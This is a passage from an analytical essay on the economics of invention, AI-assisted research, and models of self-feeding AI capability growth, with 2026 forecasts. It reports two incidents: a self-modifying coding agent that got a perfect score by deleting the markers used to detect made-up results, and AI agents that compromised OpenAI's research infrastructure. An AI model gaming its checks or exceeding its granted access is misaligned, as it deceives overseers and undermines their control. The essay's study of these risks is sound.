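The case still supports Felin and Singell. A list of the airplane's parts would include wings, an engine, propellers and bicycle chains, but not the correct value of k or the best shape for a wing. Some of the parts also did not exist in usable form. Engine makers would not supply a light enough engine, so the Wrights had one built, partly of aluminum. Ship propellers did not suit air, so the Wrights designed theirs as rotating wings, using their wind tunnel data. Samuel Langley, whom Ogburn and Thomas list alongside the Wrights, had a much more powerful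 engine, but his full-size machine crashed on both attempts in 1903.

Felin and Singell recognize that people can tidy up stories like this in hindsight, and reply that the Wrights left unusually full notes and letters. Those records show what the brothers were thinking, but two famous successes cannot show how often equally careful people with equally clear theories failed.

Their other example of success, Guglielmo Marconi, also shows how broadly the word "theory" can be used. Most physicists thought radio waves traveled only in straight lines and so could not cross the Atlantic. Marconi suspected that they might follow the Earth's surface or reflect off the atmosphere, and in 1901 he reported receiving a faint signal in Newfoundland sent from Cornwall. He had no worked-out explanation, and scientists described the reflecting layer only later. He also tested 300 to 400 kinds of metal filings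 for his detector, which looks a lot like tinkering. Felin and Singell even apply the word "theory" to babies who drop things from a high chair. If every purposeful act involves a theory, then the claim that theories guide invention is almost as hard to refute as the claim that inventions have parts.

The theory-led view would be more informative if it predicted which inventors succeed. For example, it could predict that, given the same parts and budget, teams that write down a causal explanation before they build need fewer attempts than teams that don't.

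### What Arthur already includes

Arthur could reply that his stages of invention already include most of this. His "principle", an idea for using a phenomenon, is close to Felin and Singell's "theory". The Wrights' work also fits his description of invention as solving one problem after another at different levels, since they needed thrust, which meant designing a propeller, and that took them back to the wind tunnel.

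The criticism applies better to the TAP equation, which gives combining a glider with an engine the same average chance of success as combining a glider with an ink pot. An average like this may be good enough for counting goods over thousands of years, but it cannot help anyone decide which combinations to try.

Arthur's own account also leaves insight partly unexplained. He complained that Usher and Schmookler put a flash of insight at the center of invention without explaining how it comes about. His stages explain what an insight has to accomplish and why some inventions start from a need and others from a discovery, but they do not explain why Whittle saw that a turbine could replace the piston engine when other engineers who knew about turbines did not.

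### Possibility, pace and direction

Felin and Singell think the two views answer different questions. Biologists similarly distinguish why a trait has lasted over generations from how genes produce it in one animal. On this reading, combination explains what people could make at a given time and, partly, the order in which they could make things. The computer is good evidence for this limited claim.

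Koppl and colleagues say their model explains the pace of technological change over at least the past two thousand years, but they chose its success rates to fit the record of output. Those rates stand in for how many people were looking, what they understood, and who paid them. The Roots of Progress suggests modeling these influences directly, by giving each possible invention a yearly chance of appearing that rises with the need for it and with the number of educated people who have the time and money to try. Researchers could test this explanation by estimating those chances from one period and using them to predict how long inventions took to appear in another.

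The direction of invention depends even more on things outside the existing stock of technology. The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology expects anti-aging creams to develop faster than cheap mosquito nets. Manufacturers have the components for both, but the people who most need the nets have much less money to spend than the people who buy the creams.

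## What happens when AI searches for the combinations

Inventors have to find a few useful combinations among an enormous number of useless ones, and AI can help them search. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) describes two ways it can do this. Some programs find existing knowledge that a researcher needs. BenchSci, for example, scans millions of scientific papers to find how well particular antibodies and similar compounds worked in experiments. Other programs predict which new combinations will succeed, as Atomwise does for molecules that might become drugs.

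### How better search could speed up growth

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a researcher can use only Aᵏ of the A existing pieces of knowledge, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is one half, that means 100 pieces out of 10,000, or 1 percent, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1 percent. The share shrinks as knowledge grows, which is how the model represents the burden of knowledge.

As with the ingredients in Jones's recipes, s pieces within reach form 2ˢ combinations. In each period, the researcher makes

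b · (2^(c·s) − 1) / c

discoveries, where b measures how easy discovery is in general and c is the return to extra combinations. The table shows the result when b is 1.

| Pieces within reach (s) | Discoveries if c is 0 | If c is 0.01 | If c is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 100 | 620 |
| 200 | 139 | 300 | 20,460 |
| 400 | 277 | 1,500 | about 21 million |
| 1,000 | 693 | 102,300 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |

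When c is zero (strictly, as it approaches zero), discoveries grow only in proportion to the number of pieces. This is like starting from a combination that already works and changing one piece at a time, because 100 pieces allow only 100 such changes. A positive c means researchers can search a larger share of the possibilities.

AI could raise all three numbers. Better tools for finding papers would raise k, which in the model makes growth permanently faster. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and they never duplicate each other's work, raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. A higher b speeds up growth only for a while.

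Better predictions of which combinations will work would raise c. If c stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by assuming that c falls to zero as the stock grows, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search technology to handle. In their model, an AI breakthrough in prediction therefore gives growth a temporary but possibly large boost. The assumption is plausible, but they chose it partly because unlimited acceleration would make the model break down.

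The outcome also depends on how quickly c falls. Suppose c starts at 0.05 with 100 pieces within reach and halves each time that number quadruples. Discoveries still rise from 620 to 40,920 and then to about 84 million, even though c is heading toward zero. To prevent an explosion, c has to fall about as fast as the number of pieces within reach grows, and nobody has measured whether it does.

A positive c would also make teamwork more valuable. According to the table, two researchers who can each reach 100 different pieces make 200 discoveries separately when c is 0.01, but 300 if they pool their knowledge. They gain nothing from pooling when c is zero.

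### Why firms might turn back to nearby ideas

Even if AI makes unusual combinations easier to find, companies may not want to pursue them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. Physics and economics, for example, are far apart, and combining them produced econophysics. Distant combinations succeed less often but are worth more. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until the next innovator displaces it.

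AI does a share α of the research tasks, and in the simulations the success rate at distance d is proportional to

e^(−d/(1 + 2α)).

AI helps most with distant combinations. Compared with no automation, full automation nearly doubles the success rate at a distance of 1 and raises it about sevenfold at a distance of 3.

Automation also helps competitors, which shortens the inventor's monopoly. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a monopoly that earns $10 million a year is worth about $67 million if it lasts ten years on average, but only $18 million if it lasts two. This reduces the value of every innovation by the same percentage, so it alone would not favor nearby combinations. But Bazzichi and colleagues also assume that a distant combination opens up more research for others, so it attracts more rivals, who displace the inventor sooner. Without this assumption, more automation would always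 lead firms to more distant combinations.

In the main simulation, the chosen distance rises until AI does about 80 percent of the tasks and then declines. Knowledge keeps growing faster anyway, because innovations come more often. With other settings, the distance peaks when AI does about 25 percent of the tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 percent. The researchers did not estimate these settings from data on real firms, so the model shows that a reversal is possible but not when to expect one.

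The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reached a more dramatic conclusion. It predicted that under full automation firms would combine only ideas that were practically identical. In that version, AI's power in research was proportional to

α^κ · (1 − α)^(1−κ),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.6, AI is most powerful when it does 60 percent of the tasks. Its power falls to 73 percent of that peak at 90 percent automation, 31 percent at 99 percent, and zero at 100 percent. Bazzichi and colleagues had reasons for expecting a decline. AI may steer researchers toward fields that already have plenty of data, and firms with similar tools may all get the same suggestions. But these reasons do not imply that AI with no human help would be useless, and the collapse followed from a formula that assumed it.

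The October revision drops the formula. AI's help now keeps increasing with automation, and competition causes the retreat to nearby ideas. This makes the argument stronger, but it now supports a weaker conclusion, because the distance declines without collapsing.

The revision also finds that firms usually aim closer than is best for society, because they ignore what later inventors gain from their discoveries. This is true as long as a typical discovery adds less than about 172 percent to the stock of knowledge, as almost any real discovery would. The comparison keeps automation and the number of research firms fixed, so it does not show what would happen if a government paid firms to aim further.

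### Scientists who aim for what AI can use

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) gets nearly the opposite pattern. In his model, scientists make discoveries and other people use AI to apply them. The AI can fill gaps between known results but cannot go beyond them. If researchers know what a drug does at 10 and 50 milligrams, the AI can predict its effect at 30 but not at 100. It is perfectly reliable across gaps up to a certain width and gives no help with wider ones.

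Suppose a scientist extends knowledge by a distance d. Without AI, people have to guess at everything in between, and in suitable units the discovery is worth

d − d²/6.

If AI can fill the gap, a discovery at distance d is worth the full d. Suppose research costs almost nothing. A scientist without AI would choose a distance of 3, which is worth 1.5. AI with a range of 1 doesn't change that choice, because a discovery at distance 1 would be worth only 1. With a range of 2, the scientist does better by moving in to distance 2, where the discovery is worth 2. With a range of 4, the scientist moves out to distance 4.

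Scientists thus ignore weak AI, become less ambitious with moderate AI, and become more ambitious with strong AI. The middle stage disappears if research is expensive enough. Gans does not consider that stage harmful, because the less ambitious discovery is more useful. In a related model from *Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), AI also encourages exploration when it can span wide gaps and incremental work otherwise.

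In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, by contrast, a little automation encourages ambition, but a lot may discourage it. The two results do not strictly conflict, because one concerns the range of an AI that applies discoveries and the other concerns the share of research tasks that AI performs. Gans's scientists also have no rivals who could take their profits, so a company in a competitive industry might respond to better AI differently from a university laboratory. His assumption that AI only fills gaps is more realistic for a program that predicts protein shapes than for a system that can work out new results itself.

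### Whether AI has narrowed research so far

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects in 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI and found about 311,000, or 0.75 percent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

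Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Scientists who used AI still had higher output when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but the AI users may have differed in other ways, such as working in richer laboratories. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI triples a scientist's output.

The study measured the range of topics with software that places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. It then measured how widely samples of papers spread across that space. The typical spread was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for those that didn't. Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

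This comparison does not support Hao and colleagues' claim that AI is shrinking the range of topics scientists study. They compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, not science before and after AI. AI papers make up less than 1 percent of all papers, so they could not have narrowed science as a whole by much. Some AI papers may also look alike because they use the same methods. The narrowing was linked to AI papers being more common on topics with plentiful data, while funding priorities made almost no difference.

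The AI papers also had smaller teams, with about 1.3 fewer scientists on average. Most of the difference was in junior researchers, who averaged 1.99 per team instead of 2.89. Agrawal and colleagues had suggested that better prediction makes it more rewarding to pool knowledge in larger teams, but teams can still shrink if AI also does work that junior researchers used to do.

AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, allows a cleaner test. Working out a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly got access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses a database of about 570,000 important proteins. Only 8 percent of them already had a shape found by experiment. The predictions added little for these proteins, so this group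 could serve as a comparison for the rest.

After the AlphaFold2 release, basic research on proteins without a known shape rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins with one. AI had turned attention toward neglected proteins, the opposite of what Hao and colleagues' findings might suggest. Both results make sense if researchers choose topics that have data. An AI tool that needs a lot of data draws them to topics that already have it, while AlphaFold2 supplied data on proteins that had lacked it.

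The evidence on AlphaFold2 is mixed. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) studied about 530,000 proteins and found that experiments to determine their shapes moved toward proteins closer to existing knowledge. For proteins that the predictions covered fully, new experimental results rose by 41 percent, and follow-up results on already studied proteins rose by 64 percent. Hill and Stein saw almost no change in the overall rate of such experiments, but the two findings are compatible if work shifted from some proteins to others. The studies also used different measures, and papers on what proteins do could spread to new proteins even as experiments on their shapes stayed closer to familiar ones.

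### Whether testing now sets the pace

Hill and Stein also checked whether the predicted shapes had led to more early drug research. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so researchers test early on whether a candidate molecule does this. For the three years after the release, Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests on the proteins whose shapes AI had revealed. The data are noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. Still, a known shape was apparently not enough to make a protein a promising target. Researchers may first need to learn what the protein does and whether changing it would help a patient.

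Two other studies found that later stages lagged behind. Codreanu and colleagues reported in September 2026 that many scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity far more than the number of software releases.

Such a lag can arise when AI speeds up only one stage of a project. Suppose a project takes 8 weeks to plan and 12 weeks to test. If AI makes the planning ten times as fast, the project takes 12.8 weeks instead of 20, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if planning were instant, testing would still take 12 weeks.

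In that sense, the processing limit is still the one in Weitzman's model, the number of combinations that people can afford to test. AI makes this limit more noticeable by supplying candidates faster than laboratories can process them.

A backlog by itself does not show that research has stopped speeding up, because better predictions can raise the rate of discovery without any increase in testing. Imagine 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 10 would work, and a laboratory that can test 50 per round. If it picks at random, it will find on average one working drug every two rounds. If AI ranks the candidates well enough to put six of the ten working drugs in the top 50, the laboratory will find six in one round. The backlog after one round is 950 in both cases, but the AI-ranked tests find twelve times as many working drugs.

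The benefit depends on how good the ranking is, and judging the ranking takes expertise. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research on drug companies in which AI helped most at firms that knew their field well enough to filter out false positives. A laboratory that can't tell good suggestions from bad ones may choose its 50 tests no better than before.

The gap between coding and releases is harder to attribute to testing. Before releasing a program, a company has to review the code and fix its faults, but it also has to decide that the program is worth releasing. The extra code may have little value, or programmers may have used AI for improvements that do not need a new release. To show that testing is the bottleneck, a study would have to speed up testing alone and see whether releases then catch up with coding.

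How far AI can relieve the limit depends on what a test involves. A computer can run a program's automated tests in minutes, so AI can write the code, see what fails and try again. A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, however quickly AI proposes the next molecule. Protein shapes are somewhere in between. For some purposes, a predicted shape can replace an experiment that would have taken months. But structural biologists also use the predictions as starting points for their own experiments, which they have continued to publish at about the same rate as before.

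## Whether AI capability accumulates by feeding on itself

Growth in AI capability is self-feeding if more capable AI makes further progress faster. Much of AI research consists of writing and testing software, so AI may speed up its own development more than it speeds up drug trials. Growth can be self-feeding without being self-directing, which would mean that it continued in the same way whatever people decided. Savings that earn compound interest feed on themselves, but their owner can still withdraw the money.

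### When self-feeding growth becomes explosive

Economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^φ,

where A is the level of technology (here, AI capability), dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort and c is a constant. Jones's equation for new ingredients has the same form. As there, λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

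Suppose AI does the research, and the effort it supplies is proportional to its capability, so that R = kA. Then

dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(λ+φ).

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is greater than 1, this rate rises as capability rises, and growth blows up after a time of

1 / ((λ + φ − 1) · g),

where g is the growth rate at the start. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, percentage growth fades.

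Suppose λ = 0.75 and capability initially grows 10 percent a year. If φ = 0.5, λ + φ is 1.25, and capability becomes infinite in the model after 40 years. The first doubling takes 6.4 years, and each later doubling takes about 16 percent less time than the one before. If φ = −0.25, λ + φ is 0.5. Capability takes 20 years to quadruple, by which time growth has slowed to 5 percent a year, and another 40 years to quadruple again.

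Even in the slower case, AI feeds on itself in a weak sense, because its capability grows by a larger amount each year. So evidence that AI helps build better AI doesn't show that growth will explode.

Estimates of φ differ even in sign. Agrawal and colleagues showed that the standard research equation is a limiting case of their model of combining knowledge. In that model φ is positive, because a larger stock of knowledge gives each researcher more pieces to combine. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses λ = 1 and φ = −2, based on work by Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity.

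The two may be compatible, because φ depends on how one measures A. If productivity rises as the sixth root of the number of pieces of knowledge, then a φ of 0.5 when A counts pieces of knowledge becomes a φ of −2 when A measures productivity. AI capability has no agreed unit, so nobody can determine φ from a chart of test scores.

### What a fixed supply of computing power would change

AI researchers need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas. Suppose that

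R = A^a · C^(1−a),

where C is computing power and a is the weight of AI's own capability. If C is fixed, the exponent of A in the growth equation falls from λ + φ to λa + φ. In the explosive example, growth now blows up only if a is greater than two-thirds. If chips limit research completely, so that better AI gets no more research out of them, only φ remains. The table starts each case at 10 percent growth a year.

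| Role of fixed computing power | Exponent of A | Growth once A has doubled | Growth once A is 100 times higher | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 11.9% | 31.6% | after 40 years |
| Minor (a = 0.8) | 1.1 | 10.7% | 15.8% | after 100 years |
| Equal weight (a = 0.5) | 0.875 | 9.2% | 5.6% | never |
| Complete limit | 0.5 | 7.1% | 1.0% | never |

After one doubling, the second and third cases differ by only 1.5 percentage points, so a few years of noisy data could fit either, even though only one ends in an explosion.

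In reality, the supply of computing power has grown quickly. If it grows at a steady rate in the equal-weight case, capability eventually grows three times as fast. Progress can then continue indefinitely, but only if people keep adding chips.

### Weak links in the economy

Chips are one example of what economists call a weak link, an essential input that holds back everything else. Jones and Tonetti treat the whole economy this way. In their model, output requires many tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI could do unlimited amounts of the tasks that now make up a share s of costs, output would be multiplied by

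(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With σ = 0.3, unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by only about 18 percent. This calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If the freed resources could do the remaining work equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and the gain would be nearly 80 percent.

The full model includes feedback, because new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including some research tasks. Research is paid for out of total output, which rises by more than 1 percent when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. If research input R is proportional to A^m, where A is the stock of ideas, a blow-up requires λm + φ > 1. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, m has to be greater than 3.

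Jones and Tonetti fitted one version to American private business, where m is about 2.9. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as computers have, and m is about 6.2. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

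The first version's value of 2.9 is so close to the threshold of 3 that a modest error could put it on the other side. Jones and Tonetti also relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the yearly advantage of machines over workers in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

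Tom Davidson and his co-authors find more potential for explosive growth. According to Bazzichi and colleagues' summary, their 2026 model links research fields in a network, and growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations help explain how. When capital's share of income is steady, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to growth, where x is the rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks. With σ = 0.3, adding 20 percentage points to annual growth would require that share to halve about every five years. If the share shrank at an ever-increasing rate, growth could explode even though people would always have some tasks left.

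The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly the last human tasks will be automated. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, likewise attributes the divide mostly to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers sooner, because faster growth requires automating nearly every task, whereas a criminal with a powerful AI might need to break only one essential system.

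AI companies could speed up long before the rest of the economy, because they have fewer kinds of tasks to automate and most of those tasks are done on computers.

### AI systems that rewrite code

Two systems from 2025 show the feedback on a small scale. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which proposes changes. An automatic test scores each changed program, and the good ones join the collection. This resembles Arthur and Polak's circuit experiment, except that the language model makes informed guesses, while their program wired parts together at random.

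AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power. These savings are useful at Google's scale, but it would take about 70 improvements of 1 percent to halve the training time. Google's engineers chose the problems and wrote the tests.

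The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, modifies its own code. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run programs. The agent proposes a change to that software, and the system tests the new version on real programming problems. The system keeps working versions in an archive and picks from them when choosing what to modify next. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 percent.

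The system did worse when the researchers removed the archive and made it build only on the latest version. The line leading to the best agent included versions that scored lower than their parents. Lenski and colleagues had seen something similar in digital organisms, where a harmful mutation sometimes came before a useful one.

But the language model never changed, so the system could not improve its most important component. Agents could also cheat on its test. In one experiment, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results.

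Later systems searched more efficiently. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve needed about 150 attempts to slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result on a puzzle about packing circles into a square. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chose which agents to modify by how well their descendants did, because an agent's own score poorly predicted how much its descendants would improve.

By the autumn of 2026, AI was contributing to new models as well as to the software around them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining.

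### How much research AI agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. The Rundown AI gives estimates of how often agents completed a delegated task without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. Running time measures only how active the agents were, though, and researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and low-quality output.

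Success also varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers users. If a project needed one training-run check and one such inference task, and the results were independent, agents would complete both only about 20 percent of the time. People would have to step in for most such projects, so the weak-link problem also applies within a laboratory.

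The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings used to calculate this share. The 26 percent figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which counts successes among tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

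Neither company's figures show how much faster its models improve as a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 11-week investigation, which drew on internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and about 15 interviews. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

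The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

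This is still the best evidence that AI development feeds on itself. It supports the assumption that R rises with A but does not establish that λ + φ is greater than 1. Progress would also speed up if better agents doubled research effort once and then stopped improving, but no explosion would follow. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to measure how much each further gain in capability raises the rate of progress, if at all.

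### Forecasts that AI researchers will arrive in 2027

If AI causes 80 percent of the extra 0.9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated METR's estimate as a major surprise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November 2026.

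They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

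Their methods give different dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Group's earlier model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

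The straight-line forecast does not assume that AI will speed up research any further, so a 2027 date requires the recent pace to continue but does not require explosive growth. The methods are less independent than they appear in the table, since several rely on recent data from the same company.

The group has changed its forecasts repeatedly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. The November revision followed. A later estimate from METR could move the dates again, in either direction.

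The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues think that growth feeds on itself but that people can still stop it. They want people to slow development substantially, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

### What people still decide

People's decisions affect the quantities in the growth equation.

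| Decision | Who makes it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | investors and company boards | researchers and computing power |
| Chips | manufacturers, and governments that license exports | computing power |
| Electricity | utilities and regulators | how many chips can run |
| Release | developers | revenue, and who else can build on the model |
| Law | legislatures and courts | any of the above, and which experiments are allowed |

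Some of these decisions only change the timing. In the example with a sum of 1.25, halving the initial growth rate would delay the blow-up from 40 years to 80. A permanent cap on computing power could prevent the blow-up, if chips matter enough to research. Holding back a release may have less effect than it seems, since a developer can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 over safety and security concerns. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Some of the work later resumed. People could still stop the process, but by then the agents had already done something their operators did not want.

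Controlling the pace also requires knowing when to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is a weak safeguard if experts with access to the company's data can't agree on whether a model has reached it.

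### Whether competition leaves a real choice

Many people think these choices are mostly unavailable in practice. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and the world becomes only a little safer because the rivals continue. Each company may keep going even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Governments face the same problem with other countries. OpenAI's pause is only a partial answer to this argument, since the company was protecting its own systems and the pause was temporary.

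The argument is strongest against voluntary restraint by one company and weaker against rules that bind all companies, because a company that slows down along with its rivals does not fall behind. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Whether governments could agree on such rules and enforce them is a political question outside the scope of growth equations.

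The combinatorial account gives some support to the view that competition leaves little choice. When many groups have the same components, several of them often find the same combination, so one group's restraint may only delay it. This applies especially to algorithms, which others can easily copy once they know about them.

A company that knows how to build an advanced AI system still needs chips to train it, and few companies can make the best ones. Governments can therefore slow development by restricting sales. American export controls, for example, restrict which Nvidia chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies can buy.

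How long such control lasts depends on the alternatives. Arthur and Polak's program got stuck without the full adder, but some of Lenski's digital organisms found ways around missing steps. Chinese developers have another source of AI chips in the Chinese company Huawei. Export controls will hold those developers back less if Huawei makes better chips and more of them.
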